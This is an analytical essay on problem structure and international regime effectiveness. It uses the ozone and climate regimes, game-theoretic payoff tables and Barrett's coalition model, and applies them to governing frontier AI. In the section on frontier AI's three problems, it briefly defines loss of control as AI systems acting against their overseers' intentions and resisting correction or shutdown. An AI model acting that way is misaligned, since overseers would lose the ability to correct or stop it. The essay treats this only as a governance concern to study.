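# Problem structure in international regimes and how frontier AI scores on it

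## What international regimes are and how their success is measured

An international regime is a set of agreed rules, norms and decision procedures by which states govern one issue, usually with a treaty at the centre. The political scientist Stephen Krasner wrote the standard definition in 1982, and stressed that a regime exists where the participants' expectations converge. A regime therefore includes more than its treaty, such as the meetings where governments revise the text, the secretariat that collects their data, the scientific panels that advise them and many unwritten habits. States have built regimes for trade, telecommunications, nuclear materials and endangered species, among other issues.

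Some international regimes work far better than others. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, counted the regimes for the ozone layer, Antarctica and the Rhine among the successes, those for climate and desertification among the relative failures, and many in between. Political scientists explain part of the difference by problem structure, meaning the features of a problem, such as incentives, capacities and information, that shape how hard it is to solve by agreement. They call a problem malign if the parties' interests conflict and benign if those interests largely coincide. The same analysis applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, on which governments have so far agreed very little. But any claim that problem structure predicts success depends on how success is defined, and Young suspected that some disputes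 over whether regimes work are really about definitions.

### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

Outputs are the regulations and infrastructure that put a treaty into practice, such as a timetable for phasing out an ozone-depleting chemical. Outcomes are changes in what the relevant actors do, such as factories no longer making the chemical. Impacts, which Young calls problem solving, are changes in the problem itself, such as a thicker ozone layer.

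Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. States can adopt rules that nobody follows. They can also follow every rule while the problem gets worse, if the rules are too weak or leave out an important source of harm. The evidence is also weaker at later stages, because anyone can read a regulation, but showing that it caused a change in the atmosphere takes a long causal argument.

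Regime effectiveness is how far a regime changes behaviour or solves its problem, compared with what would have happened without it. It is hard to measure mostly because of that comparison. After a treaty, emissions might fall only because of a recession or a cheaper technology, or they might rise but more slowly than they would have without the treaty.

### The effectiveness formula

In 1992 Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, proposed two separate comparisons. To find out whether a regime matters at all, a researcher compares its actual performance with the no-regime counterfactual, the estimated state of affairs had the regime never existed. To find out how much of the problem remains, the researcher compares actual performance with the collective optimum, the outcome at which no party can gain more without another party losing. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz later combined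 the two comparisons in one fraction. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, give the history and defend the result:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

E is effectiveness, AP is actual performance, NR is the no-regime counterfactual, and CO is the collective optimum. The numerator is the improvement the regime achieved, and the denominator is all the improvement that was possible.

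Suppose a group of countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant a year without a regime and emits 60 with one, while the collective optimum is 20. Then E = (60 − 100) / (20 − 100) = −40 / −80 = 0.5, so the regime has delivered half of the possible improvement. A score of 0 would mean that the regime had no effect on emissions, and a score of 1 would mean that emissions had reached the collective optimum.

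The same 60 units of emissions can produce very different scores. If a cheap substitute would have arrived even without the regime, and emissions would then have been 70, E drops to 0.2. If the optimum is 50 units, because deeper cuts would cost more than they are worth, E rises to 0.8. Observed emissions are the same in both cases, but the other two numbers in the formula are estimates of hypothetical outcomes.

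### Why the two estimates are hard

Researchers have to reconstruct the no-regime counterfactual, most often by asking specialists. Helm and Sprinz, and a separate team under Edward Miles, gave experts a coding manual and asked them to imagine a world without the regime. Other options include simulating each government's decisions, or calculating how far each country would cut the harmful activity if it weighed its own abatement cost (what it gives up by cutting) against the damage it suffers itself, ignoring harm to its neighbours. Researchers can also start from the situation just before the regime and try to work out how much of the later change the regime caused. Without that second step, the method assumes that nothing else changed.

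Helm and Sprinz used game theory to define the counterfactual as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no state could do better by changing only its own conduct. Young objected in 2001 that many games have several such equilibria. He also argued that the approach rules out any coordination between states in the regime's absence, which makes the counterfactual too pessimistic and the regime seem more effective than it is. His other objection was that it neglects population, technology and economic growth. Hovi and colleagues accept that games can have multiple equilibria and that no game captures every driving force. They reject the objection about coordination because some equilibria involve a fair amount of it.

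They fall back on the argument that researchers can often manage without exact values. If the error is about the same before and after a change in the rules, the two scores will still show whether effectiveness went up or down. This is persuasive when researchers are tracking one regime over time. Hovi and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between regimes, where it looks weaker because experts' errors about a world without the ozone regime may differ in size, or even direction, from their errors about a world without the climate regime.

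The collective optimum is also difficult to define because it partly depends on values. Many problems have several outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and those outcomes differ in who bears the burden. An economist might choose the one with the largest net gain, a fisheries biologist the largest catch that the stock can sustain, and a diplomat the best deal that is politically feasible. Both research teams advise against using the treaty's own target instead, because states write those targets themselves and may well pick ones they already expected to meet. Young also worried that a regime could score highly on its chosen measure and still do more harm than good because of its side effects.

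### The ozone regime

In the mid-1970s, chemists predicted that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments recognised the problem and promised to cooperate on research, but did not agree to cut CFCs. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole the same year. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and what is now the European Union signed the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989.

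The first version of the protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs over 12 years. The parties have since amended it five times to cover new chemicals and accelerated the phase-out schedules six times. They also set up a fund through which richer countries pay for the transition in poorer ones. Every country has joined. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties went beyond protecting the ozone layer and agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement gases that do not deplete it but strongly warm the climate.

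The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. Impacts take much longer because the gases persist in the atmosphere for decades. Under current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

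Single years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO's ozone bulletin (2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the belt of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. Without the regime, the difference would presumably have been greater than this comparison with past levels shows, because emissions would have had more years to grow.

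Two facts complicate the success story. First, many people and some governments gave up CFC spray cans by 1980, before any treaty existed, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. Part of the decline would therefore have happened without the treaty, and economists have used such evidence to argue that analysts give the regime too much credit. Second, the protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products, because its drafters expected this use to decline and little of the material to escape. Instead, the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and the resulting emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, according to a study covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Neither fact comes close to overturning the verdict. A phase-out of 99.5 per cent, in every country, is hard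 to explain by voluntary restraint.

### The climate regime

The climate regime began on a similar plan, with a general convention first and emission cuts to follow. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto set binding emission limits only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every state promised to submit a pledge, but each state chooses its own and is not legally bound to achieve it. The United States has left the agreement twice, and its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

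Fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 75 per cent between 1990 and 2024. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict cut oil use. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. That would be more than in any earlier year (Katz-Rosene, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, 2026).

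The UN Environment Programme concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid warming of more than 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the Paris goals. Its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. National pledges would lower that only to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). To return to 1.5°C by the end of the century, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but their new pledges add up to between 11 and 15 per cent.

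The climate regime has thus produced many outputs, but it is failing on impacts. Its effectiveness in the strict sense is harder to determine. If actual performance is 2.8°C, the optimum is 1.5°C, and the world would have been heading for 4°C without the regime, the formula gives 0.48, nearly the score in the worked example. If cheap solar power would have brought warming down to 3°C anyway, it gives 0.13. These counterfactuals are only illustrations, but serious people could defend either, and the regime itself may have helped make solar power cheap.

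The two regimes also overlap. CFCs are potent greenhouse gases, and Young reported in 2011 that the ozone regime had done more to reduce greenhouse gas emissions than the climate regime had. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs were good for the ozone layer but bad for the climate. A regime's score therefore depends on which problem the analyst is measuring, and this matters a great deal for AI.

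### Frontier AI and its three problems

In late 2026 the leading developers of frontier AI are three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several of these release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. To train a frontier model, a developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's parameters to fit vast amounts of data. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Serving the finished model to users also takes a great deal of computing power.

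People who call for an international agreement on AI have at least three different problems in mind. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them. Misuse means third parties, such as criminals or terrorists, use AI to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry means that states compete for military or economic advantage through AI, so that one state's gain harms or threatens another.

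Loss of control, misuse and rivalry between states each need a separate counterfactual, optimum and score, because a single score for AI would hide the differences between them. A handful of developers and their governments could do much to prevent loss of control in the most advanced systems, whereas anyone with a downloaded model and suitable hardware can misuse it. No government wants to lose control of its AI systems, but many want to be ahead of their rivals. The same rule can also affect each problem differently. A ban on publishing the parameters of powerful models would make misuse harder but do little about loss of control inside the companies, and it might intensify rivalry by widening the gap between states that have such models and states that do not.

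International rules for AI exist in late 2026, but no treaty limits how capable a model developers may train. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a legally binding Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU's AI Act goes further for companies that sell in the EU. Since August 2025 it has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the rest is voluntary, including the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019, the code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in 2023 and the safety commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul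 in 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue, but neither can make binding rules. Together, these arrangements amount to slightly less than the ozone regime had in 1985 and less than the climate regime had in 1992.

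## What makes a problem malign or benign

The ozone and climate regimes began on the same plan, but only the ozone regime led to deep cuts. Underdal suggested that a gap like this could have two sources in *Explaining Regime Effectiveness*, the outline for a research group he led at Norway's Centre for Advanced Study in 1999–2000. Some problems may be easier to solve because they are intellectually simpler or politically more benign. Some groups of states may also do better because they have stronger institutions or attack the problem with more skill and energy, advantages he called problem-solving capacity.

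Which explanation is right matters because, if the ozone layer was an easy problem, diplomats who copy the Montreal Protocol for a hard one will probably be disappointed. Skjaerseth (1992), in *The ‘successful’ ozone-layer negotiations*, gave roughly this warning five years after governments signed the protocol. But diplomats can act on it only if they can tell an easy problem from a hard one without looking at how it turned out.

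### Underdal's three components

Underdal set out his account in the first chapter of *Environmental regime effectiveness* (2002), a book he edited with Miles and four others. At the benign extreme, every party wants the same thing. A problem becomes more malign as incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages increase.

Incongruity is the gap between an actor's own costs and benefits and those of the whole group. Suppose six friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and one of them wants a dish that costs £30 but is worth only £10 to her. It adds £5 to her share, so she orders it, and the other five pay £25 between them. If all six reason like this, they end up with a bill that none of them wanted. With pollution, the benefit is usually shared instead of the cost. A government that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it cuts too little.

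Asymmetry means that the problem affects the actors differently. Two neighbours who both play loud music at night can each offer to stop if the other does, but if only the upstairs neighbour plays the drums, the one downstairs has no noise to give up in return. Differences in what the parties want also limit what they can all sign. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, takes from Underdal's 1980 work on fisheries the lesson that if everyone has to consent, negotiators must weaken the agreement until the least ambitious party will accept it.

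Cleavages are cumulative when the same parties oppose each other on issue after issue. In a block of flats, for example, the owners might vote on a playground, a new lift and a limit on holiday lets. If those who lose on the playground tend to win on the lift, the owners can trade votes, and most will accept an occasional loss. If the older owners oppose the young families on every question, the smaller group loses every time, and its members have nothing to trade and little reason to trust the next proposal.

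### How researchers scored malignity

Miles, Underdal and their colleagues compared 14 regimes. Most were environmental, such as those for whaling and oil pollution at sea, but the team also included satellite telecommunication and nuclear non-proliferation. They divided regimes into parts, or into phases before and after a major change, which gave them 44 cases, 37 of which they could use to study effectiveness.

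The team wrote case studies first and then coded them numerically. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young 2011) describes how coders rated problem type. They judged how the parties themselves perceived the problem and ranked it from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). The scale is ordinal, so a 4 is more malign than a 2 but can't be read as twice as malign. In the team's core model, malignity and problem-solving capacity explain effectiveness, either directly or through the level of collaboration between the parties. Uncertainty about the problem was a separate variable.

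Scoring perceptions makes sense because governments negotiate on the basis of what they believe, but hindsight can bias the scores. A coder who knows that states solved a problem may conclude that they never disagreed about it much, and some of the link between benign problems and success would then come from the coding. Dividing regimes into phases helps a little, because a problem can get one score before a turning point and another after it. The 14 regimes include ozone but not climate, so the usual description of climate as strongly malign comes from other work.

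### Three games and the remedy for each

Game theory describes the incentives more exactly. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff and the second is Country 2's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

In a coordination game, the parties mainly need to do the same thing. Two countries might be choosing a technical standard for radio equipment:

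| | Country 2 adopts standard X | Country 2 adopts standard Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 adopts standard X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 adopts standard Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Country 1 prefers X and Country 2 prefers Y. But once both have settled on X, Country 2's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched, so a common standard is enough without inspections.

A collaboration game is harder. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Say that a cut in pollution costs 3 to the country that makes it and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the two countries:

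| | Country 2 cuts | Country 2 does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Country 1 does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the simplest form of incongruity. Each cut brings the two countries a total benefit of 4 at a cost of 3, but the country that makes the cut bears the whole cost and gets only 2 of the benefit. Country 1 therefore gains 1 by not cutting, whether Country 2 cuts (2 instead of 1) or not (0 instead of −1). The same is true for Country 2, so neither cuts, and each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get if both did.

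A promise to cut will not hold here unless something changes the payoffs. Cheating gains a country 1, so an expected penalty of more than 1 removes the temptation. If the fine is 4, inspectors must catch more than a quarter of the cheating, and if they catch only a tenth, the fine must be above 10. Countries can also punish cheating by ending cooperation. Suppose they face the same choice every year and each will stop cutting for good once the other cheats. A cheat then gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 1 every year, so cheating does not benefit a country that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Both sanctions require monitoring, because the countries must be able to find out who cheated.

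In an upstream/downstream problem, one country causes the harm and another suffers it. Here a clean-up costs the upstream country 3 and is worth 5 downstream:

| | Upstream country | Downstream country |
|---|---|---|
| **No clean-up** | 0 | 0 |
| **Clean-up without payment** | −3 | 5 |
| **Clean-up, with a payment of 4** | 1 | 1 |

The downstream country cannot threaten to pollute in return, because its own dirty water flows away from the upstream country. But it can pay the upstream country not to pollute, and any sum between 3 and 5 leaves both better off. Such payments have worked, though they may seem unfair to the victim. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, cite the fur seal treaty of 1911, which succeeded because Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting seals altogether. The negotiators had rejected a deal based only on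 mutual restraint.

A single payoff table cannot show cumulative cleavages, because they depend on each country's position across several games. If two countries are each upstream on one river and downstream on another, they can swap clean-ups. Each loses 3 by cleaning up and gains 5 from the other's clean-up, so both come out 2 ahead without any payment between them. If the same country is upstream on both rivers, the cleavage is cumulative and that swap is impossible.

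Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, uses these games to predict how states will behave. He expects them to write more careful monitoring rules for collaboration and upstream/downstream problems than for coordination problems, and to rely on sanctions in collaboration problems and on rewards in upstream/downstream ones. He also expects them to keep their promises most often in coordination problems and least often in upstream/downstream ones. In their joint review, Mitchell and Underdal agree that negotiations go more easily when the states that cause a problem also suffer from it.

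Mitchell admits that real problems are messier than this. Distinctions that are clear in a two-player table become hard to apply when dozens of governments each have several motives, and one treaty may have to address more than one game at once.

### One score or several

Underdal's scheme has several rivals. Mitchell sorts the features of a problem into four families, namely incentives, capacities, information and norms. Incentives are what the games describe. The other three families cover reasons for failure that have little to do with temptation:

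- **Capacities.** A government may want to protect a forest and lack the money or the officials to do it. States that diagnose a problem this way tend to offer financial help and training instead of threatening sanctions.
- **Information.** Scientific uncertainty makes states slower to change what they do, but it also leads them to give scientists a larger place in the regime. If states cannot easily observe each other's conduct, more of them will cheat, and negotiators will take more trouble over monitoring.
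- **Norms.** Some treaties arrive when most people already disapprove of the activity, and states then accept stricter rules and break them less. Other treaties have to create the disapproval, or work against norms that support the activity.

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal started the "rational design" project in 2001 to explain why states build the institutions they do. Mitchell summarises the factors they list as distribution problems, enforcement problems, the number of actors and the asymmetries among them, and uncertainty. A distribution problem arises when several agreements would be better than none but the parties rank them differently, as in the quarrel over standards X and Y. An enforcement problem is the temptation to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma. One of the project's claims is that greater uncertainty leads states to create more centralised institutions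 and allow themselves more flexibility.

The three schemes overlap roughly as follows:

| Feature of the problem | Underdal | Mitchell | Rational design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to let others bear the cost | Incongruity | Incentives | Enforcement |
| Unequal stakes | Asymmetry | Incentives | Distribution, asymmetry among actors |
| Same opponents on every issue | Cumulative cleavages | – | – |
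| Doubt about the facts or about other states' conduct | Separate from malignity | Information | Uncertainty |
| States unable to comply | – | Capacities | – |
| Existing approval or disapproval | – | Norms | – |
| Number of actors | – | Outside the four families | Number of actors |

Mitchell objects mainly to how Underdal adds the items on his list into a single malignity score. He grants that the score helps show how hard a problem is and what it would take to solve it, but it cannot be used to predict what kind of agreement states will write. An overfished sea and a polluted river might both score 4, even though the first calls for inspectors and penalties and the second calls for a payment to the polluter.

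Mitchell also needs the detail because the features of a problem that make states likely to comply also influence the rules they write, so a researcher can easily credit the rules with something that the problem caused. To avoid this, he compares regimes with similar problems and sees where their designs still differ. For example, eight multilateral agreements manage tuna fishing on the high seas, although two of them never entered into force. If all eight had a scientific committee, that would suggest that tuna fishing more or less requires one, and the committee could not explain why some of the agreements work better than others. But some agreements set quotas, while others set a minimum fish size or a closed season, so the negotiators evidently had a choice of fishing rules.

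Underdal knew that the malign/benign distinction was simple and, as Mitchell reports, defended it on empirical grounds. Victor, who worked with Underdal in the 1990s, observes that anyone can find hundreds of variables in a complex environmental issue, and he admires Underdal for focusing on the few that matter most. A longer list of variables would also be hard to test with a small number of cases. A 1998 study by Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson used at least 16 features of the activity and the countries involved. Even if each feature could only be present or absent, 16 of them would allow 65,536 combinations, and Miles's team had 37 usable cases.

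Both positions seem right for their purposes. Someone testing whether regimes fail more often on hard problems can use one number, and probably has to, but someone drafting a treaty needs to know why the problem is hard. That is also a reason to keep the components separate when scoring frontier AI. A workable compromise is to report incongruity, asymmetry and cleavages separately, each as present or absent. This gives only eight combinations, which a few dozen cases can just about support.

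### Ozone

The ozone problem did not look benign to the governments that began negotiating over it in 1981. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFC spray cans and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its members little for years because their factories had plenty of spare capacity. Each side was in effect proposing that the world adopt its existing policy. They had not agreed by 1985, so the Vienna Convention requires no cuts.

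Mitchell and Underdal's review describes a common pattern in which states worried about a problem press for an institution, while less vulnerable states and threatened firms resist. The advocates may then have to settle for joint research and statements of intent. The review finds that the ozone and climate regimes both fit this pattern reasonably well. Initial conflict therefore does little to distinguish the two regimes.

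Underdal's components explain the ozone case better. Incongruity was real, since a country that made CFCs kept the profits while the added ultraviolet radiation affected every country. But it was smaller than it first appeared. In the pollution game above, a cut costs 3 and brings the country that makes it only 2. If its own benefit were 4, it would make the cut regardless of what the other country did, and the dilemma would disappear. By the time of the Montreal Protocol, the US government estimated that the United States was in about that position, mainly because of the skin cancers it expected to prevent.

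The sharpest asymmetry was between rich and poor countries. Developing countries had caused little of the damage, but a phase-out required them to give up a cheap technology just as they were beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up the fund for poorer countries. This was an upstream/downstream problem inside a larger collaboration problem, and the fund was the matching remedy.

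Cleavages were not very cumulative, because the sides changed from one dispute to another. The main dispute of the early years divided the United States from Western Europe, its allies on most other questions, but they were on the same side in the later dispute over money.

Skjaerseth concluded that the parties had faced quite a benign political problem, and that they discovered this as they learned more about its ecology, technology and economics. On a scale that measures perceptions, the score should therefore change over time, perhaps from 3 in the early 1980s to 1 or 2 in the early 1990s. It is harder to say whether the problem had been benign all along. Mitchell and colleagues note that choices about institutions can alter the structure that later negotiators face, and the protocol gave firms a reason to develop substitutes. To the extent that this made the problem easier, a benign score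 would give the regime too little credit. The same review also cites the role of Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, as evidence that structure did not decide everything. His role stands out because the negotiations succeeded before scientists had settled all their doubts.

### Climate

Victor writes that climate change has a "deeply malign structure", because a serious solution requires decades of cooperation with strong incentives to defect throughout. The incongruity is large even for big countries. A country that spends $1 billion on cuts that prevent $3 billion of damage worldwide gets back $600 million if it would have suffered a fifth of that damage, and $60 million if it would have suffered a fiftieth. Underdal's later review, *Climate Change and International Relations (After Kyoto)* (2017), adds that the costs of cutting emissions come long before the benefits,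 so the politicians who impose the costs will mostly be out of office when the benefits arrive.

Some emissions cuts are worth their cost to the country that makes them. Victor's examples in 2016 were China, whose leaders cared more about urban smog than about global warming, and India, which wanted a reliable power grid. Policies that serve these goals can also slow emissions growth, and the Paris Agreement lets governments offer them as pledges. Such pledges avoid the incongruity because they start where national and global interests coincide. Victor thought this was a promising way to build confidence, but he expected that major cuts would eventually need a much more integrated treaty.

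Underdal's 2017 review describes the asymmetry as a stark mismatch between guilt in causing the problem and vulnerability to it. The poorest countries suffer heavily from warming that they did little to cause. Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia, seemed to Victor keen to make the Paris Agreement as ineffective as possible, since its success could threaten their main source of income. By the logic of the upstream/downstream game, the victims should pay the polluters to stop, but many of the victims of warming are poor and many of the polluters are rich. The vulnerable countries ask to be paid instead. At Copenhagen in 2009, richer countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and in Paris the parties made that sum a minimum. Much of this money may be fair and useful, but it gives the largest emitters no reason to emit less.

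The cleavages over climate change are closer to cumulative than they ever were for ozone. The 1992 convention divided the world into developed and developing countries, and Victor reports that this division affected almost every discussion in Paris, because developing countries were determined that developed ones should bear most of the cost. The same division runs through most modern global environmental agreements, so it is hard to trade a concession on one subject for one on another. But Saudi Arabia and the small island states both count as developing countries and want nearly opposite things. Governments have kept using the two categories, although Victor calls them increasingly meaningless now that China, Brazil and Korea have grown so much richer.

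Better science has not made up for any of this. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) use climate as their example of a malign problem on which scientists largely agree, and they judge that political conflict matters much more than scientific doubt. However, they define malign problems as those marked by deep political disagreement, so using malignancy to explain failed negotiations comes close to saying that they failed because the negotiators disagreed. Underdal's components avoid most of that circularity, because an analyst can ask who would bear the burden, who would benefit and who opposes whom before the talks begin. Climate looks malign on all three questions, and a coder could hardly have given it less than a 4 at any point since 1992.

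## The number of key actors

Underdal left the number of parties out of his malignity score, but Victor recalls that in Underdal's 1980 work on fisheries it was one of the two variables that mattered most, along with conflicts between the parties' preferences. The number of parties deserves its own score because a larger group can fail where a smaller one would succeed, even if every member is in the same position and wants the same result. Only key actors count, meaning those whose participation an agreement needs in order to work. The world has nearly 200 states, but most of them never made CFCs and do not train frontier AI.

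### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if its members would rather stay than leave. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties under this condition achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A simple version of his model has N identical states that pollute the same atmosphere. Each state chooses how much to abate, meaning how far to cut its pollution. If a state abates q and all the states together abate Q, its payoff is:

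bQ − (c/2)q²

Here b is what each state gains from one unit of abatement anywhere in the world, and c determines how fast costs rise. The first cuts are cheap, and each further cut costs more than the last.

When a state has abated q units, the next unit costs it cq and brings it a benefit of b. A state outside the agreement therefore stops at b/c, where the two are equal. Members of an agreement choose their abatement together and count the benefit to the whole group. In a group of k members, the next unit is worth kb, so each member abates kb/c. If all N states joined, each would abate Nb/c, the collective optimum. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* finds the same pattern in a more elaborate model where states also invest in clean technology.

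Now suppose that one of the k members considers leaving. Its own abatement would drop from kb/c to b/c, which would save it (k² − 1)b²/2c. But the remaining k − 1 members would have one partner fewer to consider, so each of them would abate b/c less. Total abatement would fall by 2(k − 1)b/c, half of it from the leaver and half from the others, and the leaver would lose 2(k − 1)b²/c in benefits. It therefore stays if

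2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

Because k² − 1 equals (k − 1)(k + 1), this simplifies to 4 ≥ k + 1, so k can be at most 3. The numbers in the table are in units of b²/c.

| Members | Cost saved by leaving | Benefit lost by leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leave |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | Leave |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leave |

In a group of three, each member is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that it stays. This limit of three is the same whether the world has 5 states or 200, because outsiders abate b/c whatever the members do. It doesn't depend on b or c either, because both cancel out. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the incentive to join as a carrot and stick, because members abate more when a state joins and less when it leaves. The carrot grows in proportion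 to the size of the group, but the cost of membership grows with the square of that size.

An agreement among three states achieves a lot if there are only a few states in total and almost nothing if there are many. Total abatement is Nb/c without an agreement and N²b/c at the optimum, a gap of (N² − N)b/c. Each of the three members abates 2b/c more than it would alone, which adds 6b/c, so the agreement closes 6/(N² − N) of the gap. This fraction is also the agreement's effectiveness score under the formula that Hovi and colleagues defend, if performance is measured by abatement. It equals 1 for three states, 0.3 for five, about 0.07 for ten and about 0.00015 for 200.

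### When larger agreements hold

Real treaties are much bigger than this. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad, and economists call the mismatch a paradox. One possible explanation is that big treaties do very little. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) confirms that large groups can be stable if the cost of an extra unit of abatement levels off as states abate more. But the existing members must then multiply their own abatement to make it worthwhile for another state to join, so they have to start from a tiny amount. In one example with 100 countries, a group of 23 is stable, but each member abates less than a trillionth of a trillionth of what it should.

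The model also lets states choose any level of abatement. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studied a problem in which each country either cooperates or does not, and found that the limit can be anything from two countries to all of them. Suppose that cooperating costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Four countries can sustain cooperation. Each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and if one quit, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and would quit too, so the first would lose the benefits by leaving. Five countries cannot, because one could quit and still benefit from the other four, which would keep cooperating.

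If cooperating costs 199.5 instead, the same reasoning allows all 200 countries to cooperate, but each gains only 0.5 after the cost. At a cost of 3.5, full cooperation would bring each country 196.5, but countries can't sustain it. Barrett concludes that they can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. In *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation*, Neumayer (2001) describes the choice as one between narrow agreements and shallow ones. He adds that this choice matters most when the benefits and costs of abatement are both high, as with greenhouse gases. If costs are low, countries will do much of the abatement on their own.

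The threat to stop cooperating permanently, which in theory sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, does not sustain it in large groups either. Neumayer objects that after one country cheats, both sides would gain by resuming cooperation, so a cheat can expect forgiveness. In Barrett's analysis, the problem gets worse as the number of members grows, because those who punish a cheat also harm one another, and when there are enough of them they would rather leave the cheat unpunished.

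Harstad is more hopeful about agreements that limit emissions but let each state decide how much to invest in clean technology, as the Kyoto Protocol did. A state that expects new talks soon will invest little, because the others will demand deeper cuts from whoever has the cleanest technology. So if one expected member stays out, the rest can sign a short agreement while they wait for it, and everyone invests less. This makes staying out less attractive and can lead every state to join, but only if states are patient, clean technology is neither too cheap nor too expensive, and members are free to choose how long the agreement lasts. If its length is fixed in advance, the agreement is again limited to three members.

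Evidence from treaties partly supports the pessimists. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that fewer countries ratify those with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, while offers of assistance led substantially more countries to ratify. But the sample included only treaties whose text governments had already agreed on. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never get that far, so the study probably understates how much a large number of actors hinders cooperation.

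### Rivalry between two states

Two key actors may not be the ideal number, even if fewer is generally better. Barrett's model assumes that states care only about their own payoffs, but real states may also care about who gains more, especially if they could one day fight each other. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) showed that this concern does the most damage to cooperation when there are only two states.

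Suppose each of two states values an outcome at its own payoff minus r times the other's. If an agreement brings both a gain of g, each values it at g − rg, or (1 − r)g. When r is 0.5, the agreement is worth half of g to each state, and when r is 1, it is worth nothing, however large g is.

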